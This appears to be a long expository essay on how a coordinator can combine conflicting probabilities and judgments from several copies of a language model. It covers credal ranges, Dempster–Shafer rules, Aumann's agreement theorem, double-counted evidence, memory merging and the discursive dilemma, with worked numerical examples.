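In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built a system that uses such ranges. They trained several adapters (small sets of additional weights) for one model, using the same data but different settings. Each adapter gives every possible answer a probability. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible under this rule.

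Suppose two adapters give these probabilities to three answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adapter | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second adapter | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Range | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.20 |

A plain average would choose A, with a probability of 0.475. The system would instead return A and B, because their ranges overlap, and drop C, because its highest probability is below A's lowest.

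On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to a single answer 73 to 91% of the time, and was right 89 to 98% of the time when it did. Corrupting the text that a question was about reduced the share of questions it committed on from 87 to 92% down to 65 to 71%, so the adapters disagreed more often when the evidence was bad. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the adapters all shared the same underlying weights, so errors in those weights would not show up as disagreement.

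The rule has other drawbacks for a coordinator with many copies. If every copy assigns a probability of 0.51 to a yes-or-no claim, the system commits to it, because the rule responds to disagreement and ignores how unsure each copy is. Adding copies can also widen the ranges but never narrow them, so one badly wrong copy in a thousand can prevent the system from settling the question. A coordinator could use the range that contains the middle 90% of the reports, but it would then have to justify choosing 90%.

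### Turning conflict into stated ignorance

Another approach, Dempster–Shafer theory, dates from the 1960s and 1970s. It divides a total belief of 1 for each source between the possible answers and a reserve for "I don't know". For example, one document might support answer A with 0.8 and another might support the incompatible answer B with 0.8, each leaving 0.2 unassigned.

To combine them, we multiply every part of the first by every part of the second. The product of the two 0.8s is 0.64, and it belongs to a combination that can't be true, since A and B exclude each other. Of the rest, 0.16 supports A, 0.16 supports B, and 0.04 remains unassigned. The rules differ in what they do with the 0.64:

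| Rule | A | B | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's: discard the conflict and rescale the rest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Yager's: move the conflict to "don't know" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

Oddly, Dempster's rule gives a combined ignorance of 0.11, lower than the 0.2 in each document, even though the two documents flatly contradict each other. Like the multiplicative pool, the rule assumes that the sources are independent, and it is identical to that pool when neither source leaves any belief unassigned.

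Yager's rule avoids this but can depend on the order in which we combine the sources. Suppose a third document also supports A with 0.8. If we combine the two documents that support A first and then add the one that supports B, A ends up with 0.19. If we combine the two conflicting documents first and then add the third, A ends up with 0.70. Combining all three in one step gives 0.19, which seems very cautious when two of the three sources agree.

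*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. A small model estimates how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. The system combines these estimates using a compromise in which an adjustable setting determines how much of the conflict becomes ignorance. If the remaining ignorance is low, a larger model answers the question. If it is higher, the model explains that the sources disagree, and if it is very high, the model declines to answer. On a set of questions with ambiguous evidence, the system made up answers 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an existing method that checks the quality of retrieved documents but doesn't measure conflict between them.

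### Can a range settle a decision?

The main objection to ranges is that people and programs eventually have to act. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets to argue that ranges permit irrational choices. The first bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second has the opposite payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

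With a single probability p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. So whatever p is, at least one of the bets is worth taking. But if p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet's expected value ranges from −$7.50 to $12.50. A permissive rule then allows someone who considers the bets one at a time to turn down both, even though taking both would guarantee a gain of $5.

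Chandler replies that Elga hasn't shown that only single probabilities satisfy the principle behind this argument. A slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one way of making decisions with ranges, though not with all. Among AI agents, a coordinator that knows both bets are coming can evaluate them together, which makes the problem easier to avoid. The problem is harder to avoid when separate copies each receive one bet and none sees the whole sequence.

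Even if it is rational to use ranges of probabilities, they may not help much with difficult choices. One proposed rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range, and the rule that Manchingal and colleagues use is even more permissive. Both rules can permit several options at once. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities and applies them to decisions about climate change, but reaches largely negative conclusions about how far such rules can settle what to do.

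How much a disagreement matters depends on the decision threshold. Suppose two agents give a lemma probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, and assigning more agents to it is worthwhile if its probability is above 0.2. Then the coordinator should assign them and doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. If the threshold is 0.6, the two probabilities lead to different actions. If the decision can wait, the coordinator could put a little effort into finding out why the agents disagree. Otherwise, it needs either a single probability or a default action chosen in advance.

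## What should copies do when each has seen different evidence?

Two copies of a model that have read different documents should give different credences, at least until they compare them. A well-known theorem implies that they should then agree. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational parties start with the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both parties know the two credences, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Aaronson stresses in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this holds even if neither party knows what sort of evidence the other has.

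### Aumann's agreement theorem

To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that copy A's credence is 0.7 and copy B's is 0.4. A's evidence divides the situations that this common knowledge leaves open into groups, and A can't tell apart the situations within a group. A's credence must be 0.7 in every group, or it wouldn't be common knowledge, so the probability of the claim over all these situations is 0.7. B's evidence divides the same situations into different groups, and the same reasoning makes that probability 0.4. But A and B have the same prior, so the probability can't be both 0.7 and 0.4.

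Announcing two credences once usually isn't enough, because each copy changes its credence when it hears the other's. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example that needs three announcements. Three fair coins determine the probability that the answer to a question is yes. It starts at 0.5 and then changes three times:

- up by 0.20 if the first coin is heads, down by 0.20 if it is tails
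- up by 0.15 if the first two coins match, down by 0.15 if they don't
- up by 0.10 if the number of tails among all three is even, down by 0.10 if it is odd

Suppose copy A has seen the first and third coins, both heads, and copy B has seen the second, which is tails. Given all three coins, the probability is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45. A doesn't know how the second coin landed, so it reports 0.70. B infers from this that the first coin was heads, and reports 0.55. A then infers from B's report that the second coin was tails, and reports 0.45, the correct probability.

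If the copies had exchanged only verdicts, A would have answered yes, then B, then A again, although no is slightly more likely. Over all the ways the coins can fall, exchanging only verdicts leads to the worse answer a quarter of the time.

Aaronson found that conversations don't need to be very long for the theorem to apply. To bring their credences within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, two parties need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. With both ε and δ at 0.1, that is about a thousand messages, up to a constant factor. Two bits per message are enough.

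### How well do copies fit the theorem?

Critics of the theorem most often attack its assumption of a common prior. The argument for the assumption is that if two people have different priors, something such as their schooling or friends must have made them differ, and they had the same prior before that. Aaronson follows this argument back to the possibility that the difference is in their genes. Copies of one model start out identical, so no such influence has made their priors differ. They are also less likely than two people to interpret the same sentence differently.

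Baccelli and Stewart quote Aumann's view that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not when people have innately different priors. Copies come closer to sharing priors than models with different training do, unless their prompts have given them different personas.

Copies also fall short of other conditions for agreement. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) breaks an agreement theorem down into four conditions. One is that the parties form the same probabilities whenever they are looking at the same situation, which copies don't reliably do because their reasoning varies randomly. Another is that each party reasons consistently with conditional probabilities, but a copy's credences in related claims may be incoherent. A third is that the parties are certain of their own beliefs, and a model that gives a different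 number each time someone asks hardly meets this condition.

Limited computation is a further problem. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the world, a perfect Bayesian needs a probability for each of 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson designed a procedure for parties with limited computation whose running time doesn't depend on the number of facts, but is exponential in 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε = 0.1.

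One consequence of the theorem's assumptions could be used to test how far copies are from the ideal. Suppose B gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and A replies that its own credence is 90%. A should expect B's next credence to be 90% on average, though B may end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else it knows. If A instead expects B to meet it halfway, A isn't treating B as a rational reasoner with the same prior.

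### Why evidence is better to share than credences

Copies can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose copy A has seen how one fair coin landed, copy B has seen how another landed, and the claim is that the two coins match. Each copy gives the claim a probability of 0.5 whatever it saw. They agree immediately, their credences are common knowledge, and announcing 0.5 again will never change either credence. If each copy instead reported how its coin landed, both would know whether the coins match.

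Credences are also hard to interpret without context. In the three-coin example, B could interpret A's 0.70 only because it knew which coins A had seen and how they affected the answer. A credence reflects any mistakes the sender made in reasoning, whereas a copy that receives the evidence itself can reason about it afresh.

Shi and colleagues tested whether two agents navigating a maze do better when they exchange credences. Each agent saw a map of the six-by-six maze with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed every cell. The agents exchanged messages for up to four rounds before each move. For GPT-5 and two smaller GPT-5.4 models, exchanging stated probabilities for the next move worked no better than exchanging only the preferred move. For GPT-4.1-mini, it worked slightly better.

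The researchers then trained a small network to correct each stated probability, using the agent's own report and the previous message. After four rounds, this at least doubled the share of mazes solved compared with uncorrected probabilities. But part of the improvement came from the mazes' layout. They all started at the top left and ended at the bottom right, so 97% of the correct moves were down or right. Simply replacing any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

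Even when each agent received its partner's full response, the success rate was close to zero for both models tested. But GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, so it could handle the combined evidence. When the raw evidence fits in one context window, a program can put it there without asking the agents to describe it.

Relying on conversation to bring the evidence together is also risky because a group can get the answer wrong even when its members have enough information between them. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which each member of a group has some facts in common with the others and some that nobody else has. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models, using tasks where no agent can reach the right decision from its own facts but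 the group can reach it from all of them together. *Consilience* (2026) summarises the results for 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups often settled on a wrong answer, and stronger reasoning ability did not reliably help. Human groups have a similar weakness, since they spend much more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only one member knows.

### Removing the common prior

Sometimes the copies can share only their credences, perhaps because the documents are confidential or too long. If their evidence is independent given the truth, the multiplicative pool is the right rule once we replace its built-in prior of 0.5 with the actual prior.

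Let the prior odds be o₀, and let the first copy's evidence multiply them by L₁ and the second copy's by L₂. The copies report odds of

o₁ = o₀ × L₁ and o₂ = o₀ × L₂.

Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of o₀ × L₁ × L₂. Multiplying the two reports gives o₀² × L₁ × L₂, which has one o₀ too many, so the right answer is

o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

Suppose the prior is 0.2 (odds of 1/4), and two copies with independent evidence both report 0.5 (odds of 1). The combined odds are 1 × 1 / (1/4) = 4, a probability of 0.8. Averaging gives 0.5, and so does the uncorrected multiplicative pool. Each copy has found evidence strong enough to quadruple the odds, even though a report of 0.5 can look like ignorance. With n reports, we multiply all the reported odds and divide by the prior odds raised to the power n − 1. A third copy with independent evidence that also reported 0.5 would raise the answer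 to 0.94.

The correction requires a number for the prior, meaning what the copies believed before their evidence diverged. This is hard to determine for people, but for copies we can run the model again on only the text they had in common. Single answers are noisy, so the coordinator should do this several times and average the log-odds.

This run should include everything the copies shared. Tammet and colleagues warn that removing the prior does not remove other causes of dependence, such as shared data. Suppose the original prior is 0.2, both copies read a report that raises their credence to 0.5, and each then finds independent evidence that raises it to 0.8. Multiplying their final odds and dividing by the odds at 0.5, their credence when they separated, gives 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, or a credence of 0.94. Dividing by the odds at 0.2 instead gives 4 × 4 / 0.25 = 64, or 0.98, because it counts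 the shared report twice.

### Counting shared evidence once

The double counting is easy to see with coin tosses, because we can add up the evidence. Suppose a model watches 100 tosses of a coin and sees 50 heads. An engineer then duplicates the model, including its memory, and each of the two copies watches ten more tosses. One sees 8 heads and the other 9.

| | Heads | Tosses | Share of heads |
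|---|---|---|---|
| First copy's full record | 58 | 110 | 52.7% |
| Second copy's full record | 59 | 110 | 53.6% |
| Both records added | 117 | 220 | 53.2% |
| Every toss counted once | 67 | 120 | 55.8% |

Adding the records counts the first 100 tosses twice and gives 53.2% heads. Subtracting the shared tosses corrects this, leaving 58 + 59 − 50 = 67 heads in 110 + 110 − 100 = 120 tosses. This is the same correction as dividing by the odds at the point where the copies separated. Averaging the two copies' percentages also gives 53.2%, so the result contains the same error, with no sign that anything is wrong.

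Double counting can make the result either underconfident or overconfident. If every bias was equally likely at the start, counting the shared tosses once correctly gives a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, while counting them twice gives 83%. The shared tosses were evenly split, so double counting them gave the new evidence too little weight. If the first 100 tosses had instead included 60 heads, and each copy had then seen 5 heads in ten, the correct chance would be 97%, and double counting would give 99.6%.

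Counting shared evidence more than once causes a larger error when there are more copies. Suppose ten copies separate after the same 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, and each then sees 9 heads in ten more tosses. The correct total is 140 heads in 200 tosses, or 70%. Adding the copies' full records counts the original 100 tosses ten times and gives 590 heads in 1,100, or 54%.

To subtract the shared part, someone has to know what it is. This is easy if every toss has a number, and much harder if the evidence is a news story that dozens of websites have rewritten. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compared ways of detecting rewrites. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that a program can measure how similar they are. By this measure, independent reports of an event were nearly as similar to the original story as rewrites were. A filter that removes similar texts would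 therefore throw out real confirmations along with the rewrites.

Messages between agents create the same problem. If one agent sends a finding to two others and both pass it on in their own words, a fourth agent receives what look like two confirmations. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated reports that all came from a single source of evidence. When the pooling rule treated the reports as independent, forecasts became rapidly worse as the number of reports grew. The simulation assumed a shared source, so it doesn't show how often real agents' reports have one.

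The safest fix is for each copy to list the documents and observations behind its message, so that the receiver can combine the lists and use each item once. But the receiver also has to be able to check the listed sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to a piece of evidence, even when nothing in the conversation authenticated the claim.

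### How much evidence is behind a credence?

A stated probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Suppose one copy has seen 1 head in 2 tosses of a coin and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started by treating every bias as equally likely, each should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of heads and n the number of tosses. That is 0.5 for both. If the next toss is heads, the copy that saw 2 tosses should move to 0.6, and the copy that saw 40 to only 0.512.

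Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction the content of a belief, and call the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They first gave a model a belief about a coin, then showed it new tosses, usually sixteen, and asked for its estimate. By varying the share of heads in the old evidence and in the new tosses, they could fit the line

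new estimate = c + a × (old share) + S × (new share).

The weight is the number of new tosses times a/S. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64. The result is the same whether the reasoner saw the tosses one by one or only read the totals.

The models' beliefs did not behave this way. Li and colleagues set beliefs in six ways:

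| How the model got the belief | What happened when new tosses arrived |
|---|---|
| A record listing 64 tosses in order | The nine models treated it as worth 20 to 53 tosses |
| A summary with the totals for 64 tosses | The nine models treated it as worth 9 to 151 tosses |
| A probability from a source with a stated track record | One of six models ignored the new tosses; the others treated the source as worth 11 to 288 |
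| An instruction to assume a probability | None of the six models changed its estimate |
| Steering: adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | Sixteen tosses mostly erased the belief in two models; a third kept it |
| Transplant: copying internal activity from the end of a long record into a short one | The short record kept its own low weight |

Ignoring the new tosses was the correct response to the instruction. However, the table's results for the instruction and the outside source come from asking how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. Asking instead for the probability that the next toss would be heads should make no difference, but when the researchers did this, four of the models revised the instructed probability. The model that had ignored the new tosses in favour of the source also revised the belief it had taken from the source.

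A more direct comparison paired beliefs that gave almost the same estimate, one from a record and one from a summary. After the same sixteen tosses, the belief from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the belief from the record in four of six models. In a fifth model, the belief from the record moved 2.5 times as far. The sixth moved both equally. Larger models were no closer to the correct weight on average.

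The steering result suggests that asking a model about a belief is not enough to test it. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the steered belief looked real and survived an irrelevant passage of text, but sixteen tosses removed most of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models recover a belief's weight by rereading the text, rather than storing a count of their evidence. That would explain why the tosses weakened the steered belief, since it had no text to support it.

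If their account is right, writing the counts down should also help, and it did. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the result. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models used the written total even when they had miscounted. Without reasoning, the larger models tested counted the heads in a record of 64 correctly at most 13% of the time, so it is better to have a program do the counting.

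Some frontier models were closer to the ideal. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated a summary and a record as each worth about 64 tosses, although Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

Agents that work for a long time often replace old text with a summary to save space. Li and colleagues conclude that a model working from such a summary doesn't respond to new evidence as it would with the original record. Since the response can be either too strong or too weak, multiplying by a constant can't fix it. A summary should include how much evidence there was, and the model should have to use that number in its reasoning. This is easy for coin tosses, but there is no such count for a belief that a lemma is true. A list of the arguments and checks behind the belief may be the best available substitute.

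### Merging the memories of several agents

Agents that keep notes for weeks have a further problem, because two sets of notes can contain the same fact in different words, or contradict each other. Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, describe a protocol for combining them. Each agent's memory is a network of claims. Every claim has a scope (such as a country), a period in which it is valid, and a status. When a claim arrives from another agent, the receiving agent's software goes through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

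1. If the claim is out of date or no longer active, reject it.
2. If no stored claim is identical or even loosely similar (an embedding similarity of at least 0.12), add it as new.
3. Otherwise, take the best match and have a small language model judge whether the two contradict each other. If they do, keep both and record a conflict between them.
4. If the two have the same wording and scope, and their periods are compatible, merge them.
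5. If their similarity is at least 0.90, their scopes and periods are compatible, and the sender doesn't have lower authority than the stored claim, merge them.
6. Otherwise, keep both and link them as related.

Suppose an agent for the EU has stored "Customer data must be retained for seven years." A paraphrase from another EU agent has a similarity of 0.93, so the software merges the two. The same sentence from a US agent has a different scope, so the software records it as a related claim. "Customer data must be deleted after two years" has a similarity of 0.86 and contradicts the stored claim, so the software records a conflict.

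The order of the steps affects how many contradictions the software finds. In an earlier version, the contradiction check applied only to claims above the 0.90 threshold, and it found 23% of the contradictions in a test set of 104 pairs. Applying the check to claims above 0.12 raised this to 96%. The software wrongly merged only one of the 78 pairs that it should have kept apart. On a more natural sample, it found all eight contradictions, but only 38% of the pairs it flagged were contradictory.

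MELD records a conflict without choosing between the claims because these steps can't show which one is true. Both claims may also be right in different places, and if the software deleted one, nobody could later correct the mistake. Even a merge only adds a link and marks one version as superseded, so people can trace and reverse it.

Someone may still have to decide which claim to act on. MELD's intended tie-break is to prefer the claim with more authority, then the more recent one, then the one with more evidence. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether this order is right, and MELD doesn't apply it automatically. Putting evidence last seems hard to defend for factual questions, since an official source with one observation would outrank a colleague with a hundred. It makes more sense for rules, such as those on data retention, because an authority can decide what the rule is.

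The simpler alternative is to keep the newer statement. This suits facts that change, such as where someone works, but when a fact doesn't change, a statement's being newer is no evidence that it's right. Lovén and colleagues compared the two approaches on updates to a claim's status. They cut the connection between three agents, gave each side a different update to the same claim, and then reconnected them. In MELD, a claim's status can only move forward, from active to deprecated to overruled to revoked, and when updates conflict, the status furthest along applies. All three agents ended up with the same status in all 30 trials. When each agent instead kept the update that reached it last, they agreed in only 11.

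That comparison is a little unfair to the simpler rule, because reliable timestamps would also have made the agents agree on which update was newest. MELD doesn't guarantee complete agreement either. When Lovén and colleagues delivered the same 16 claims in 200 different orders, the agents ended up with 177 different networks of links, and searches of the memory returned different results. Two copies could therefore receive the same claims and answer differently because the claims arrived in a different order.

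*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that stores facts separately from the agent's opinions and gives each opinion a confidence score that changes as evidence comes in. The paper contrasts it with Mem0, another memory system, which handles conflicting facts by updating its database. Two copies that store facts separately could exchange them and form their opinions again from the combined set. Like any other credence, a confidence score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, since 0.85 could rest on two observations or two hundred.

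None of these systems would solve the coin problem without more information. If the two copies store their totals in a memory where the newer statement wins, the memory might keep 59 heads in 110 tosses and lose the ten tosses that only the other copy saw. MELD would probably record a conflict between 58 and 59 heads, although both totals are correct. To get 67 heads in 120 tosses, the software needs a record that the two totals share their first 100 tosses. Lovén and colleagues leave the use of overlapping evidence to future work.

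## What if the conflicting beliefs are logically connected?

Suppose three AI reviewers check a program before its release. Claim p is that the program passes users' input to its database unchecked, and claim q is that an attacker can read the customer records. The reviewers judge p, q and "if p then q". In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so anyone who rejects p should accept it. They answer like this:

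| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | true | true | true |
| Reviewer B | true | false | false |
| Reviewer C | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each reviewer's beliefs are consistent. B thinks the input goes in unchecked but something else protects the records, and C thinks the program does check its input. Yet the majority accepts p and "if p then q" while rejecting q, which follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example with the same pattern of votes, about whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050 and whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

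The contradiction arises because a different majority supports each judgment. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that member's views are consistent, so two majority judgments can't contradict each other. But three majorities may have no member in common, and here nobody holds all three majority judgments.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If 3,000 copies split evenly among the positions of A, B and C, every vote goes 2,000 to 1,000 and the contradiction remains. If reviewers choose at random among the four consistent positions, a panel of three contradicts itself 9% of the time, and a very large panel about 25% of the time. Large panels are safer when their members tend to be right about each claim, because the majority is then more likely to be right about all of them, and true claims can't contradict each other.

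A group can also contradict itself gradually. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A coordinator that polls its agents on each question as it comes up has the same problem, since their earlier answers may imply an answer to the next question that they would vote against.

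### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers every rule that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views the members might hold, as long as each member's views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
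- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They also require the group's own judgments to be complete (it accepts every claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any claim on the list that follows from others it accepts), but no rule can meet all their requirements at once.

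List and Pettit's proof uses two claims and their conjunction, but the same argument works for the three reviewers:

1. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes counts, so the group must treat any two claims with equally many votes alike.
2. The claims p, "if p then q" and "not q" have two votes each. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three.
3. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because q follows from the first two.
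4. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept their negations. But "if p then q" is false only when p is true, so the group would have to accept p, which it has just rejected.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of reviewers, because we can add them in pairs where one member accepts p but not q and the other accepts q but not p. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three claims, so the counts stay equal. With an even number, the group can split evenly on p. Then p and "not p" get the same number of votes, so the group must accept both or neither.

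Dropping the anonymity requirement barely helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem that allows a different rule for each claim and different weights for different members. It requires only that the group decide each claim from the votes on that claim and accept whatever its members unanimously accept. If the claims are sufficiently connected, as the reviewers' three are, the only rules that always give a complete and consistent result are those that copy one fixed member.

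Settling for a rule that is almost always consistent doesn't help much either. In *Classification aggregation*, Filmus (2026) studied groups that sort objects into categories, one object at a time, and must leave no category empty. If the members' views are random and the result almost always meets this requirement, then the rule either nearly copies one member (perhaps with the categories relabelled) or almost always gives the same answer for some object, whatever the members think. Earlier papers proved similar results for claims joined by "and". But these theorems assume that members form their views independently and that every consistent position is possible. If models mostly agree, a simple majority vote among them might rarely produce contradictions.

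### The ways out and what they cost

The simplest solution is to vote on only some of the claims. Under a premise-based rule, the reviewers vote on p and "if p then q". Both claims win by two votes to one, so the coordinator infers q and should block the release. Under a conclusion-based rule, the same reviewers, with the same opinions, vote only on q. It loses by two votes to one, so the release goes ahead.

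A conclusion-based rule leaves the group without reasons for its conclusion. If an engineer asks whether the program checks its input, the group has no answer to give or to use in later decisions.

A premise-based rule can produce a conclusion that every member rejects. In List and Pettit's example, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a premise-based rule leads them to make the sacrifice.

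The result also depends on which claims the coordinator treats as premises:

| Claims put to a vote | Result of the votes | What follows | Whose position wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, and "if p then q" | true, true | q is true | Reviewer A's |
| p, and q | true, false | "if p then q" is false | Reviewer B's |
| "If p then q", and q | true, false | p is false | Reviewer C's |

Whoever chooses the premises therefore chooses the verdict. Sometimes the choice is natural, as when the premises are facts a reviewer can check in the code and the conclusion is a prediction based on them. But List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to tell which propositions are the premises, and one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

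Accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose a program is safe only if two conditions hold, and each of nine reviewers judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. The two rules would reach the right verdict this often:

| Conditions that hold | Vote on each condition | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 48% |
| One | 91% | 98% |
| Neither | 99% | over 99.9% |

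Voting on the conclusion is bad at recognising safe programs, because a reviewer has to be right about both conditions to see that the program is safe, and that happens only 49% of the time. But it is better at catching unsafe programs, so a coordinator might prefer it if the main goal is to avoid releasing them. The reviewers will sometimes reach the correct conclusion through mistaken beliefs about the conditions.

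A third option is to choose the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' views. This is distance-based merging, which computer scientists developed for combining databases that contradict each other. The usual distance between two sets is the number of claims on which they differ. The coordinator adds up each consistent set's distances from all the members and picks the set with the lowest total:

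| p, "if p then q", q | Distance from A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| true, false, false | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| false, true, false | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| false, true, true | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The inconsistent majority position has a total of only 3, but the rule excludes it. This leaves a three-way tie among the reviewers' own positions, so the coordinator still needs a tie-breaker. With more reviewers, there is often a winner. If three of seven reviewers hold A's position, two hold B's and two hold C's, A's position wins with a total of 8, against 10 for each of the others. The group then accepts q even though four of the seven reject it.

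Distance-based merging can also count one disagreement more than once. Duddy and Piggins object that two people who both accept q but disagree about p must also disagree about "p and q", so their distance is 2 even though they have only one real disagreement. If the coordinator asks about q twice in different words, the total distance for A's position rises to 6 and the totals for B's and C's rise to 5, so the tie is broken and q is rejected. Duddy and Piggins propose measuring distance as the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to turn one set of beliefs into the other.

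The method can also require a lot of computation, since thirty logically independent claims have about a billion consistent combinations. A faster version considers only the combinations that members submitted, so it always returns some member's complete position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the average-voter rule.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) applied distance-based merging to film reviews. A language model extracted each critic's opinion of the plot, script, pacing and four other aspects. A program merged these opinions, and a second model only put the result into words. GPT-5 could summarise conflicting reviews about as well without the merging step, but some other models did much worse. This is some reason to combine opinions separately, before a model writes the answer. The study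 is less useful for logical conflict, though, because a critic can consistently like the script and dislike the pacing. When no rule links the claims, minimising the number of disagreements is the same as taking a majority vote on each claim.

The coordinator could instead adopt one reviewer's whole position, which is as consistent as that reviewer. This may be unfair among people, but with copies of one model the main drawback is that the coordinator ignores whatever the other copies noticed. List and Pettit mention a milder version, in which the chosen reviewer decides only when the majority's views contradict each other.

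The group can also require more than a simple majority. With k claims, it avoids contradictions if it accepts a judgment only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it. With three claims, that means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted judgment, so at least one member agrees with every accepted judgment. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. But the group will often have no view. It reaches none on the reviewers' claims, because the majority is exactly two thirds each time. With ten claims, the group needs more than 90% agreement.

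List showed that an ordinary majority vote is safe if an odd number of members can line up so that, on every claim, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on every claim. A, B and C can't line up like this because each is alone on one claim, so all three would have to stand at an end.

All of these methods resolve the conflict without finding out who is right. In the comments on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the dilemma, one reader argues that a group should combine its members' evidence instead of their votes. Another replies that this only works if everyone considers the same hypotheses and interprets the evidence the same way. That assumption is more plausible for copies of one model than for people. Based on the votes in the example, B should explain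 what protects the records, and C should point to the code that checks the input.

### Estimates that have to fit together

The same problem affects numerical estimates. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's GDP per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
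| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Multiplying the experts' median forecast of GDP per worker by their median forecast of the number of workers gives 2,756 billion, but their median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the average forecasts gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP forecast is 3,016 billion. The two average figures differ because experts who expect more output per worker tend to expect fewer workers.

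Taking the geometric mean of each column (the cube root of the product of its three estimates) gives about 102,300 euros, 29.4 million workers and 3,004 billion euros, which are consistent apart from rounding. This works only because GDP is a product here. If the experts also had to forecast private and public spending, and these had to add up to a total, geometric means would usually break that constraint. Plain averages always preserve sums, but not always products.

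Dietrich and List prove that no rule works in general. Their theorem applies when three or more quantities are connected in a way that doesn't reduce to connections between pairs. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any consistent estimates.
- It gives a consistent result.
- It treats the members equally.
- When the group splits between two complete sets of estimates, it doesn't favour either set for its content.
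- The group's value for each quantity depends only on the estimates of that quantity.
- The result doesn't change if a member switches to it.

Averaging fails the last condition. If two members answer 10 and 20, the average is 15, but if the first member then switches to 15, the average rises to 17.5. The geometric mean fails in the same way.

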